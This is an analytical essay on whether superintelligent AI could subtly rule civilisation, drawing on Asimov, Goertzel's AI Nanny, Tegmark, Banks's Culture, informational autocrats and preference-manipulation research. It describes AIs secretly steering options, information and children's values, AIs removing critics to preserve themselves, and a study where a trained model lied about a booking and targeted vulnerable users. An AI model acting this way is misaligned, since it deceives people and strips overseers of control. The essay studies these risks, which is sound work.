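# Could Superintelligent Rulers Subtly Control Human Civilisation for the Long Run?

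## What would it mean for superintelligent rulers to control a civilisation subtly?

Subtle control by superintelligent rulers is a possible future in which AI systems far more capable than any person decide a civilisation's largest questions, while its people go on living and making other decisions much as before. For example, a world of ten billion people a few centuries from now might still hold elections that the government can lose. Its people might trade, found companies, invent machines and argue about history. But a superintelligence would always get the result it prefers on larger questions, such as whether to settle other planets, how far the population should grow and which lines of research to pursue, and hardly anyone would have noticed. The physicist Max Tegmark called one benevolent version of this the "protector god".

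Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI concerns more violent outcomes than subtle control. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted expert opinion into three camps. One expects the first builder of a superintelligence to overpower every rival. Another expects humanity to lose control of it, and then to die out or permanently lose power. The third expects AI to take over much human work without overturning civilisation. Subtle control would be a mild form of the permanent loss of power that the second camp expects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call this "permanent human disempowerment" and define it as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of any realistic way to restore it. They add that people might survive and prosper all the while.

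### Superintelligence, and how near it may be

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including planning and persuasion. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, uses almost the same definition in its forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). Amadori and colleagues note that some experts set the bar higher, at more than the combined intelligence of humanity. Ruling would probably require only some of these abilities, and not, for example, skill at writing poems. A ruler has to predict how very many people will respond to a change, and find the change that produces the response it wants.

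Forecasts of when such systems will exist moved sharply in November 2026, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study of how much AI speeds up research at a leading developer. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they expect that at some point in 2027 a company will probably do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to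 Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Heads of laboratories talk in similar terms. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports the OpenAI chief's remark that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down. The measurements behind these forecasts are limited, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the dates come from extrapolation. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli objects that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research, since progress in other fields may have to wait for data that is slow to collect. However, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and found that nearly everyone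 except company leaders had underestimated progress.

### Alignment and lock-in

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers or users intend, or what is good for them. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the technical work on alignment as making systems more controllable and less likely to go rogue, so that they do what the user intends without unwanted side effects. Developers do not yet know how to guarantee alignment. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, says that AI must not improve itself without human oversight because alignment is uncertain.

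The "or" in the definition matters here, because doing what someone asks and doing what is best for them sometimes differ, as a doctor's patients may find. A superintelligence that put people's good above their instructions could rule them indefinitely and still count as aligned in one sense of the word. If an AI obeyed perfectly, the difficulty would be whom it obeyed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues against the common view that everything depends on alignment, and its list of other dangers includes a takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence.

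Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as who rules or which values prevail, that has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. An ordinary dictatorship is not lock-in, because dictators age and armies change sides. Lock-in also differs from control. Control may be brief, and lock-in can occur without anyone being in control, as when two rival powers remain for centuries in a stalemate that neither wanted.

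### A test for control

A controls an outcome if it would have matched A's preference whatever that preference had been. This counterfactual test excludes cases where A merely gets what A wants by luck. A farmer who hopes for rain and gets it doesn't control the weather, because it would have rained even if she had wanted drought. More formally, let R be the set of outcomes under consideration, and let O(p) be the outcome that would have come about had A preferred p. Then A controls the outcome over the range R when O(p) = p for every p in R.

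A system's "preference" here means the outcome that its actions reliably work towards, whether or not it has feelings. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that catastrophic risk from AI requires neither consciousness nor hostility.

Control comes in degrees, since R can be wide or narrow and the match can hold every time or nine times in ten. A lobby that can always get a tax cut, but could never get the tax abolished, controls a small range. A ruler, in the sense used here, is whoever settles the large, lasting questions of a civilisation, whether or not they hold an office or anyone knows that they rule. Much of life is outside a ruler's range. The same is true of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In the definition that Amadori and colleagues quote, a singleton has "effective control over major features of its domain",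 which need not include most legislation or what people eat for dinner.

People can make real choices under such a ruler and still not control the result. Suppose three blocs of equal size must decide whether to spend their civilisation's surplus on travelling to the stars, lengthening lives, or restoring the wild. The first bloc ranks stars above lives and lives above the wild. The second ranks lives first, then the wild, then stars. The third ranks the wild first, then stars, then lives. In straight contests, stars beat lives, lives beat the wild, and the wild beats stars, each by two blocs to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785. Now suppose a chair chooses which two options meet first, and the winner faces the third.

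| What the chair prefers | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | Lives beat the wild | Stars beat lives |
| Lives | The wild beats stars | Lives beat the wild |
| The wild | Stars beat lives | The wild beats stars |

Everyone votes sincerely and the votes are counted honestly. The votes also matter in each contest, because the other option would have won if either of the two winning blocs had switched sides. Yet the chair, not the voters, controls the final result, because whichever of the three options the chair prefers will win.

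Voters who see through the procedure could vote tactically to block the chair. Suppose the chair wants stars. The second bloc, which likes stars least, could vote for the wild in the first round although it prefers lives. The wild would then go through and beat stars. But if the chair foresees that all three blocs will vote tactically, it can choose a different order and still get any of the three results. Its control depends on predicting the voters, and secrecy helps only by making them easier to predict. However, if one option would beat each of the others in a straight contest, no order of voting defeats it, and the chair would have to keep that option off the ballot or change what people want.

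The test needs care in that last case, because a ruler that shapes wants can give people exactly what they vote for. With both this ruler and an obedient AI assistant, the people's wishes, the AI's aims and the outcome all agree, so nobody could tell the two apart from that agreement alone. The assistant's aims follow from the people's wishes and determine the outcome, so if the people change their minds, the aims and the outcome change too. With the ruler, the AI's aims come first and shape the people's wishes, and the people then vote for what they have come to want.

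For the same reason, people can hand decisions to AI without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. As long as these work, outcomes still respond to changes in what people want.

A ruler can even pass the test without ever intervening. Suppose it would have stepped in if the people had chosen a future it disliked, but they never did. The ruler still controlled the outcome, because on the questions it cared about, no other result was ever available to the people. The objection that an unused power is no rule at all is partly right, since the people's own choices did bring about what happened.

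### What makes control subtle

A ruler controls a civilisation subtly when it decides the large questions by shaping people's options, information and wants, so that they do not notice or do not feel forced. Steering is a single act or standing policy of this kind.

Whether rule is open or hidden depends on what people know about it, not on whether the ruler uses force or steering. An occupying army rules openly by force. A secret service that kills opponents and passes off the deaths as accidents also uses force, but hides it. A government that taxes tobacco steers openly, and smokers who know who raised the price may still choose to smoke. The world in the opening picture combines steering with secrecy, but an order whose people knew about their ruler and never felt pushed would also count as subtle.

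There is no sharp line between force and steering. A ruler that ensures a certain machine is never invented removes an option as thoroughly as any police force could. This still counts as steering because nobody ever encounters a barrier or a threat.

Persuasion is harder to classify, because a ruler that only persuades people may seem to have done nothing to them. Honest persuasion offers fairly chosen reasons that the speaker believes to be true and relevant, and leaves the listener to judge them. Manipulation bypasses that judgement through lies, flattery, fear or a slanted choice of facts. The test for control helps to tell the two apart. On a question of fact, an honest persuader can lead people only to conclusions that the evidence supports. If she had wanted them to believe the opposite, she would have had to give up or cheat. So a system that could persuade people of whichever view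 it preferred would be doing something besides honest argument, even if everything it said were true. On most large public questions, there are enough true points on each side to make a one-sided case for either. The argument is weaker on matters of taste, where there may be no evidence for an honest speaker to follow.

The ruler could be one AI, many AIs, or human beings who act through AI. Amadori and colleagues describe routes to lost control that range from a single system that behaves cooperatively and then suddenly takes over, to many systems that gradually replace people in economic, political and social roles. Many AIs make up a ruler only if they act together closely enough to have joint preferences. If thousands of systems compete and produce an outcome that none of them aimed for, people may have lost control without anyone having gained it. Gradual disempowerment, in which people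 lose influence as AI steadily replaces them, could end that way. Human rulers might come to power through an AI-enabled coup, in which a few people rely on AI systems instead of human supporters.

### What it means to be a vital part

Someone who hopes that humanity would remain a vital part of a civilisation under such rule could mean that people would be needed, have influence, or flourish. People are needed if the civilisation would fail, or do clearly worse, without them. They have influence if their choices affect what the civilisation does. They flourish if they live good lives.

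A people can have any one of these without the others. Rowers chained in a galley are needed, because the ship can't move without them, but they have no say in where it goes and they live wretchedly. Citizens whose machines do all the work and obey their votes have influence, even if the machines would run just as well without orders and the citizens sink into feuds and drink. Islanders on a reserve that a distant government protects out of sentiment may flourish for generations, although the government needs nothing from them and never asks their opinion.

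The people in the opening picture seem to flourish, and they may or may not be needed. How much influence they have depends on how far the ruler's control extends. They could have a great deal of influence over every question the ruler leaves alone, but no more influence over the rest than the three blocs had under their chair.

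## What have writers imagined such an order to be like?

Writers have described rule by superintelligent machines in some detail since at least 1950. Four of their imagined orders come close to subtle control or help explain it: Isaac Asimov's Machines, which manage the world economy; Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny, which guards humanity for two centuries; Max Tegmark's protector god, which hides; and Iain M. Banks's Culture, where AIs run a galactic civilisation. All four are thought experiments, which can show that an arrangement is conceivable and sometimes that its parts don't fit together. A plan's success in a story isn't evidence that it would work in reality, because the author chose the outcome.

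### Asimov's Machines

The last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), "The Evitable Conflict", takes place in 2052. Four giant computers, the Machines, direct the economies of the world's four regions. People follow their advice because it works. Unemployment, shortages and war have ended. But nobody can check the advice, because engineers used each computer to help design a more complex one, and after ten such steps no human could understand the result. The Machines obey Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction.

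Then small things go wrong. World Steel makes 20,000 tons too much. A canal in Mexico falls two months behind. A manager in Asia loses his iodine plant because his Machine never warned him about a more efficient competitor in the same city. The head of the world government, Stephen Byerley, discovers that the manager, the canal's engineer and five of the steel company's directors all belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who resent the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' advice to discredit it, and he plans to outlaw the Society. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him he has it backwards.

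Calvin first argues that disobedience could not have caused the damage, because a Machine learns how each executive departs from its advice and allows for it. If the best output is 100 tons, and a steel director always makes 10 tons more than the Machine recommends, the Machine recommends 90. This fails if no advice would lead the executive to the best output, or if he is unpredictable because, say, he decides by tossing a coin. Calvin assumes that the executives are predictable. If they are, the Machines get the results they want whether or not anyone obeys them, so they must have wanted the losses.

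Calvin then explains that the Machines work for humanity as a whole, so for them the First Law becomes a duty not to harm humanity or let it come to harm. Economic disruption would do the most harm, and its most likely cause would be the destruction of the Machines. They must therefore preserve themselves by removing their enemies from influential posts. They do this gently, because they may hurt individuals only slightly, and only to protect a greater number. The iodine manager, for example, gets a lesser job at the new plant. The Machines must also keep this secret, because people would be unhappy to learn that machines were steering them, and unhappiness is a harm too. When Byerley's staff asked a Machine to account for the steel error, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

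By the same reasoning from the rule against doing harm, Calvin concludes that the Machines would steer the whole course of civilisation, not just a few careers. She says that nobody knows what would be best for humanity in the long run, which might be a farming life with fewer people, complete urbanisation, or a caste system. She thinks the Machines do know and will take humanity there, preferably without telling anyone.

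The weakest step in Calvin's argument is the move from protecting human beings to protecting humanity. As written, the First Law protects each person, and a duty to humanity permits things that the law forbids, such as ruining a career. Calvin infers the change from the Machines' job, and nothing in the story confirms it. The case for secrecy is also weak, because if people were likely to find out, and would mind the deception more than the truth, the same duty would require the Machines to admit what they were doing. Byerley objects that Calvin is guessing, and she agrees. A Machine with a selfish plan could have given the same reply about the steel.

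Almost nobody else in the story suspects anything. Byerley interviews the administrators of all four regions. One says his own post is largely a sinecure, and another calls the Machine a labour-saving device that his region could do without. People still remain busy and, to some extent, needed. A third administrator says that they have to find new data and think of the right questions. He adds that cotton buyers still grade cotton by touch, because nobody can put what they feel into numbers for a Machine.

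Byerley finds this horrible. Calvin replies that it may be wonderful, because every conflict is now avoidable. Besides, she says, humanity never had a say in its future, which always depended on the climate, the fortunes of war and economic forces that it did not understand. But the Machines, unlike the climate, have preferences, and if they had preferred a different future, humanity would have got that one instead. Asimov gives Calvin the last word, although according to a retrospective in Deseret News (2026), the ending leaves the verdict to the reader. In an earlier story in the book, Calvin says that a robot would make the best possible politician, and that it would step down after a decent term without ever letting people know that a robot had ruled them.

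### A nanny with a leaving date

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) seriously proposed something similar. His premises were that nobody can halt technology, that it lets fewer and fewer people do more and more damage, and that humans are losing the ability to monitor it. He thought the ideal answer would be a "friendly AI", which would keep to goals that are good for people even while it rewrote itself to become vastly more intelligent. But nobody knew how to build one, so he suggested first building a more limited superintelligence to keep the world safe in the meantime.

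The Nanny's mind would stand above the human mind roughly as the human mind stands above an ape's. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge force of robots, as well as robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes. Its builders would program it to:

- resist changing its own goals, or rapidly changing its own intelligence;
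- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods;
- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals;
- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

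People would presumably know that they had a Nanny, since Goertzel hoped that an open, international and democratic project would build it. They would spend the two centuries in good health, working out what kind of superintelligence they wanted next. But the list does not require the Nanny to tell people what it is doing. It could act in secret whenever it predicted that no strong majority would object, and if it could also shape opinion, it could prevent such a majority from forming.

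The handover gives less protection than the word "nanny" suggests, because the Nanny would pass control to another AI instead of leaving people to run their own lives, as children do when they grow up. The date is not firm either, since Goertzel picked 200 years for convenience and thought that people might launch the Nanny again if they were not ready by then. In a second paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considered a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, permanently. He answered only "Oops" to the possibility that people would discover a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it would be too late to undo the mistake.

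Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on AI risk at the Singularity Institute, objected that building a Nanny safely would be nearly as hard as building a fully friendly AI. Goertzel thought the hard part was keeping an AI's goals fixed while it radically rewrites itself, which the Nanny would not do. But the Nanny's builders would still have to choose the right goals and state them correctly. The Nanny would need to understand accurately what people value in order to judge what most of them would oppose if they knew about it, and any error could affect how it governed the world for 200 years. Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect solution and relied on the Nanny's open mind to correct mistakes, though he also admitted that it might misread the instruction to keep an open mind.

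Goertzel was more confident that the Nanny would not seek power for itself. Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, had argued that almost any AI would try to gain resources and protect itself. Goertzel replied that this applies mainly to AIs that compete with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none. But Calvin's reasoning about the Machines suggests that an AI without rivals might still act to protect itself. The Society for Humanity is no match for the Machines, yet they act against it because they can't look after anyone if they are destroyed. A Nanny with a 200-year mission would have the same reason to weaken its critics.

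Goertzel wrote that his own idea irritated him, and he agreed with people who called it odious. He compared it to government, which he also thought odious but necessary, and asked for a less odious alternative that was at least moderately realistic.

### A god, a dictator and a zookeeper

Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve long-run outcomes of advanced AI. In three of them, an AI keeps people alive and has near-total power over them. These three differ in what the people know and how they fare. The table follows the short definitions in Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017).

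| Scenario | What the AI does | What people know | How they feel about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector god | Maximises happiness, but only in ways that let people feel in control | Many doubt that the AI exists | They feel that they control their own destiny |
| Benevolent dictator | Runs society and enforces strict rules | Everybody knows that the AI is in charge | Most think it a good thing |
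| Zookeeper | Keeps some humans around | They know that they are captives | They feel like zoo animals and lament their fate |

The protector god and the benevolent dictator might care equally about people's welfare, but the god can do less because it has to stay hidden. A dictator that discovered a cure for cancer could hand it out the next morning. The protector god would have to lead human scientists to the cure slowly enough that they thought it was their own work, and patients would die in the meantime. So the god must value people's feeling of control enough to let some of them die to preserve it, even though the god is actually in control.

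The protector god doesn't need everyone to be ignorant of it, either. If many people doubt that it exists, others presumably believe in it, and it can tolerate them as long as they cannot prove that it exists.

The zookeeper's captives and the dictator's subjects both know who rules them, but the captives are miserable, while most of the dictator's subjects approve of its rule. So people who know about their ruler may fare well or badly, depending on how it treats them.

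Another of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, the gatekeeper, resembles Goertzel's permanent Nanny. Its AI prevents anyone from building a second superintelligence, interfering as little as it can. It leaves everything else to people, but the ban affects much of that too, because it holds back technological progress for ever.

Tegmark did not say that any of these futures was likely. Frank Rose, who reviewed the book in *When Machines Run Amok* (2017), complained that Tegmark neither refuted nor championed most of them, which made the exercise seem "divorced from reality". But Rose also saw that Tegmark wanted readers to choose a future instead of waiting for someone to predict it.

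### The Culture and its critics

Banks's novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, describe the Culture, a spacefaring society of humanlike people and AIs that is about 11,000 years old. Nobody needs money or has to work. People alter their bodies as they please, release drugs from glands in their own brains, and usually choose to die after around 400 years. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and the large habitats. *Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017) calls their government a "benevolent technocracy" that makes all the important decisions. The Culture has no criminal courts. Someone who commits a serious crime gets a "slap drone", a robot that follows the offender around and prevents further crimes.

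The citizens know that the Minds run things, so the Minds' rule at home is mostly open. In his 1994 essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks wrote that anyone may call a vote on any issue. But abroad, an organisation called Contact, with a branch for dirty work called Special Circumstances, pushes less advanced civilisations towards the Culture's values, often in secret. For example, it tries to stop people who deny that machines can be persons from becoming dominant on any world. Heath quotes a character in *Use of Weapons* who suspects the Culture of thinking that machines should run every civilisation. People on these worlds are closer to living under subtle control than the Culture's own citizens are, because they might see their reformers defeat a dictator and never learn that the reformers had help.

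The people of the Culture have safety, wealth, long lives and almost complete personal freedom, and their rulers are fond of them. Heath sees the appeal of this apparent utopia, but he doubts that such lives would have much meaning. When machines have solved every practical problem, whatever people do is a hobby, and nothing would change if they gave it up. Contact gives the Culture's people something serious to do, which is helping other civilisations, and it is also how the Culture spreads. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the villains of *Star Trek* who absorb every society they meet, except that Banks gets readers to sympathise with the Culture.

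Banks gave some of his characters doubts about the Culture, and may have shared them. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* fights against the Culture because he thinks its people have surrendered to their machines. Yudkowsky (2008) says in *Amputation of Destiny* that the novels are better because Banks criticised the Culture from many directions while keeping it a well-intentioned society of mostly happy people.

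Yudkowsky, who researches AI safety, had a different complaint, which was that the Minds had taken over the role of main character. He accepted that they sometimes use people as pawns, but thought that better laws or wiser Minds could stop this. He compared the Minds to Aslan, the great lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who could have beaten the White Witch without the four children. In the same way, someone in the Culture who wants something asks a Mind how to get it, and the Mind helps. Even Contact's good works do not make people important, because the Minds could do them better and faster.

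Yudkowsky tested the complaint by asking readers to imagine the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds nearby, and to say which world they would prefer. To the obvious reply that nobody could have the wealth without the Minds, he answered that this makes the Minds a necessary evil. He preferred that people grow more intelligent at a pace that suited them, perhaps until they became Minds themselves, and that nobody create powerful new minds above them in the meantime. A commenter objected that some people would want to grow much faster than others, and that the first to reach the top would then overshadow everyone else just as the Minds do.

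The complaint is strongest for people who want their efforts to affect the fate of the world. Someone who mainly wants friends, music and a long life would lose much less. Yudkowsky thought that whether people feel overshadowed depends partly on how their own minds are made, and suggested that a society with Minds in it might create people with different emotions, who wouldn't feel that way.

The blogger BorisTheBrave gives a harsher reading in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025). He treats the novels as the Culture's own flattering account of itself. He points out that its citizens are oddly alike. The Culture seems to have no sociopaths, its cults are tame, and nobody uses its technology to raise an army of clones. He concludes that humans are well-treated pets whom the Minds keep docile, probably by genetic changes and possibly by propaganda. He also thinks that the Minds have locked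 in the values of the Culture's founding Minds, and that they watch one another and destroy any Mind that strays too far.

The novels partly support this, since the Minds do manipulate their own citizens as well as foreigners. In *The Player of Games*, a drone catches Gurgeh, a brilliant board game player, cheating in a game and blackmails him into going on a mission to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a game. Gurgeh defeats the emperor, and the empire collapses. The book's last lines reveal that the drone had been working for Special Circumstances and had gone with him in disguise. The novels also support BorisTheBrave's point that the Culture designs the personalities of its drones, which are about as intelligent as people.

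BorisTheBrave's claims about how the Minds keep human citizens docile are guesswork. The Culture's people have changed their own genes, but in the passages that Heath quotes they did it for pleasure. No novel says that the Minds altered anyone to make them obedient. BorisTheBrave relies mainly on what the books leave out, and he deliberately ignores the possibility that the plots didn't need it. A few novels about spies and diplomats could easily leave out the sociopaths among trillions of people. He also removed from the essay a ship that an AI tool had made up.

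Other parts of the novels count against reading them as a dystopia of total surveillance. In *Excession*, the other Minds shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission. People can also leave. One faction broke away because it opposed a war, and a diplomat in *Excession* ends up in the body of an alien species whose company he prefers. This freedom is a reason to doubt that people are pets, since pets usually can't leave. But it doesn't give those who stay any more say over what the Minds decide. And Gurgeh went because he didn't know the truth about the blackmail, though he could have refused if he had known.

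## How could a ruler steer a civilisation without visible force?

A ruler can steer people by choosing which options they have, controlling what they learn, advising those who make decisions, favouring some people and institutions over others, and shaping what children come to want. Human governments do all five, so none of these methods requires a superintelligence. Since the 1980s, many dictators have come to rely on such methods more than on terror.

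### Dictators who manage information

Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, describe rulers who keep power by making the public believe that they govern well. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore was a pioneer, and later examples include Alberto Fujimori of Peru and Hugo Chávez of Venezuela. The paper models this as a game between a ruler, a small informed elite and the general public. Only the elite can tell whether the ruler is competent, but the public will revolt if it decides that he isn't. An incompetent ruler can buy the elite's silence, censor it, or blame bad times on outside events, though this takes money that could have raised living standards. In poor countries terror is often cheaper, and in highly modern ones the elite is usually too large to silence, so the method suits countries in between.

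To find out whether dictators had changed how they ruled, Guriev and Treisman used more than 950 sources to compile records on leaders who came to power in non-democracies after 1945 and lasted at least five years.

| Share of leaders who | Earlier group | Took power in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Had more than 10 political killings a year | 62% (took power in the 1980s) | 28% |
| Held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their peak year | 59% (took power in the 1970s) | 16% |
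| Faced allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (took power in the 1980s) | 74% |

The new autocrats also talk more like democratic leaders than like overt dictators. Words about violence made up 0.51% of the speeches of five informational autocrats, 0.65% of those of six democratic leaders, and 1.41% of those of seven overt dictators, including Stalin and Franco. The informational autocrats spoke about economic performance much as the democrats did.

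If these rulers hide their censorship successfully, ordinary people should notice it less than the elite does. Guriev and Treisman checked this with Gallup polls from 2006 to 2017, counting university graduates as the elite. Where the press was free, graduates and other people were equally likely to say so. Where it was less free, less educated people were more likely than graduates to believe that their media were free, and the gap reached almost 8 percentage points. Graduates in authoritarian states also approved of their leaders less than other people did, although they were more satisfied with their own lives.

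This evidence has limits. Killings are poorly recorded, although better reporting in recent decades should make the decline in killings look smaller than it was. The data leave out leaders who fell within five years, so we can't tell from them how often the method fails early. A degree is only a rough sign of political knowledge, and Guriev and Treisman chose the speakers partly by whose speeches they could find. The polls fit the theory, but they don't prove that managed information kept anyone in power.

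The method also has weaknesses. People who lose their jobs know that times are bad, whatever they see on television. Growth can threaten the ruler too, because it enlarges the educated class and makes it more expensive to silence. Taiwan went from open dictatorship to informational autocracy and then to democracy. A superintelligent ruler might escape both problems, since it could run the economy well and deal with educated people one at a time. But it might have to hide that it rules at all, which is a bigger secret than the failings Chávez hid while openly serving as president.

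### Five ways to steer

Most people never see what determined the options they have. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit on a doorkeeper who can close a door, jam it or conceal it. Jamming often works better than closing. Guriev and Treisman report that users in China look for a way round an outright block on a website, but not when the site is merely hard to find. Autocrats take the same approach to elections, where they now tend to let opposition parties run and then harass the candidates. Observers alleged such harassment in 29% of these elections in the early 1990s and 45% by 2012. In Peru, an aide suggested sending death threats to a television magnate. Fujimori's intelligence chief instead had the man stripped of his citizenship, so the law against foreign ownership of the media barred him from owning his television business.

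A superintelligence that wanted to keep people on Earth could do so without banning spaceflight. It could arrange for launch licences to take nine years, for insurers to demand enormous deposits, and for a cheaper engine to go unfunded, and each obstacle would have its own ordinary explanation.

A ruler that controls information can change how people see the options they still have without lying, by choosing which truths come first and who hears them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the finding that people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. On the imagined Earth, taxpayers might mostly read about what a Mars colony would cost, and engineers about how the last crew died, while the successes appeared in magazines for enthusiasts. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government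 took state advertising away from critical radio stations, which left them open to takeover by its allies, after which listeners could hear different news on the same stations.

A ruler could steer people through advice, which reaches them as they decide. A good adviser can also allow for clients who ignore part of the advice, as the Machines do in Asimov's fiction. Human advisers have different biases, which partly cancel out. If one AI advised the minister, her opponents and the journalists who cover them, a slight bias would push all of them the same way. People already delegate some of this work to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that even British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and found that some users asked for complete romantic messages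 and apparently sent them word for word. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, and the study mostly measured that potential rather than actual harm.

Advice can also entrench a mistake that nobody intended. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models one AI adviser and many users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each user has some evidence of her own, and the adviser and users also learn from each other's opinions. Everyone treats what they hear as independent evidence, so a user's own opinion comes back to her as apparent confirmation. Let N be the number of users plus the adviser, λ₁ the weight the adviser gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the adviser's. The group eventually finds the true number if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but becomes certain of a false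 one if it is greater than 1. With 100 users, setting both weights just above 0.1 is enough to produce this false certainty.

Nobody in this model is steering, and the false answer depends on chance. But the same loop should help an adviser that does want to steer, because a bias in its early advice would return to it as public opinion and grow. The model leaves out much that would help people, such as talking to one another and checking facts. Qiu and colleagues also looked at real conversations with ChatGPT. The range of ideas in users' messages narrowed after some new versions came out, as the hypothesis predicts, but in other cases it grew.

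A ruler can also change whose opinions count without changing anyone's opinions. In Singapore, Lee won over the shareholders of the main media companies, and the newspapers' own boards then censored for him. Small advantages are enough if they last. Suppose that two schools of thought start equal, and slightly more generous funding lets one grow 2% a year faster. After a century it will be about seven times as large as the other, even though its professors earned their posts and none of them changed their minds to please anyone.

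Shaping children's values is the slowest method, but it may have the deepest effect. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that early life conditions shape people's core values, and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. A ruler that supplied the tutors, games and bedtime stories could raise children who thought of space as a place for robots. As adults they would feel no pressure to stay on Earth, since they would never have wanted to leave. Every society shapes its children on purpose, and most people think schools should teach fairness and tolerance. But parents, teachers, churches and friends usually influence children in different ways, whereas a ruler of this kind could make them all promote the same values.

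### When it is easier to change the wish than to grant it

An AI might start to steer people even if nobody planned it. A system rewarded for matching its actions to what people want can either do what they want or get them to want what it does, and the second may be easier. *Position* (2024), whose argument began to circulate in 2023, concludes from this that even a truthful AI that does only what people intend isn't good enough, because people's intentions can be manipulated. Developers might therefore have to protect people's long-term agency as a separate goal.

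*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) traces the central point to 2019, when co-author Stuart Russell argued that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) called for a "preference science" that would separate acceptable influence from manipulation.

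Carroll and colleagues formalised the idea. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, and he rates the first one at −100. Once converted, he rates each one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories yields a total of zero after two steps and +100 after three. So if it plans at least three steps ahead, it will convert him.

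They also proved a more general result about cases in which an AI can change someone's preferences once, irreversibly. If the best long-run average rating after the change is higher than any the AI could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. A ruler that plans for centuries would be an extreme case of such a system.

Choosing a better goal does not easily fix this. A system that followed Bob's original preferences would respect them if he started out sensible, but if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would work to keep him one. A system that followed his final preferences could do anything to him that he would approve of afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals and found a serious flaw in each. The most cautious goal allows only actions that every possible version of Bob would prefer to having no AI, which often leaves the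 AI with nothing to do.

These are proofs about simple models, but training can also produce the behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users. In one task it had to book a trip with a tool that didn't work. It learned to claim it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of going, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another task, only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. When the researchers filtered the worst conversations out of the training data, the manipulation sometimes just became subtler.

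Williams and colleagues built settings that rewarded manipulation, so their results don't show how common it is in real products. Some evidence suggests that real users reward it too. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least moderate potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of the opposite danger, that AI systems which hold people to their past preferences could slow changes in a whole society's values. Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence what people want, and propose limits on how. One limit requires that people approve, at the end, of the course their lives have taken. A ruler that had reshaped those people would easily meet this requirement, so protection against such a ruler depends heavily on the other limits, which include a bound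 on manipulation.

### How small nudges add up

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much a weak but steady push could do. Let x(t) be average support for settling other planets in year t, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each year the ruler nudges opinion by u points, and opinion drifts back towards a baseline b, which is what people regard as normal. The number r is the share of the gap that closes in a year:

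x(t+1) = x(t) + u − r(x(t) − b)

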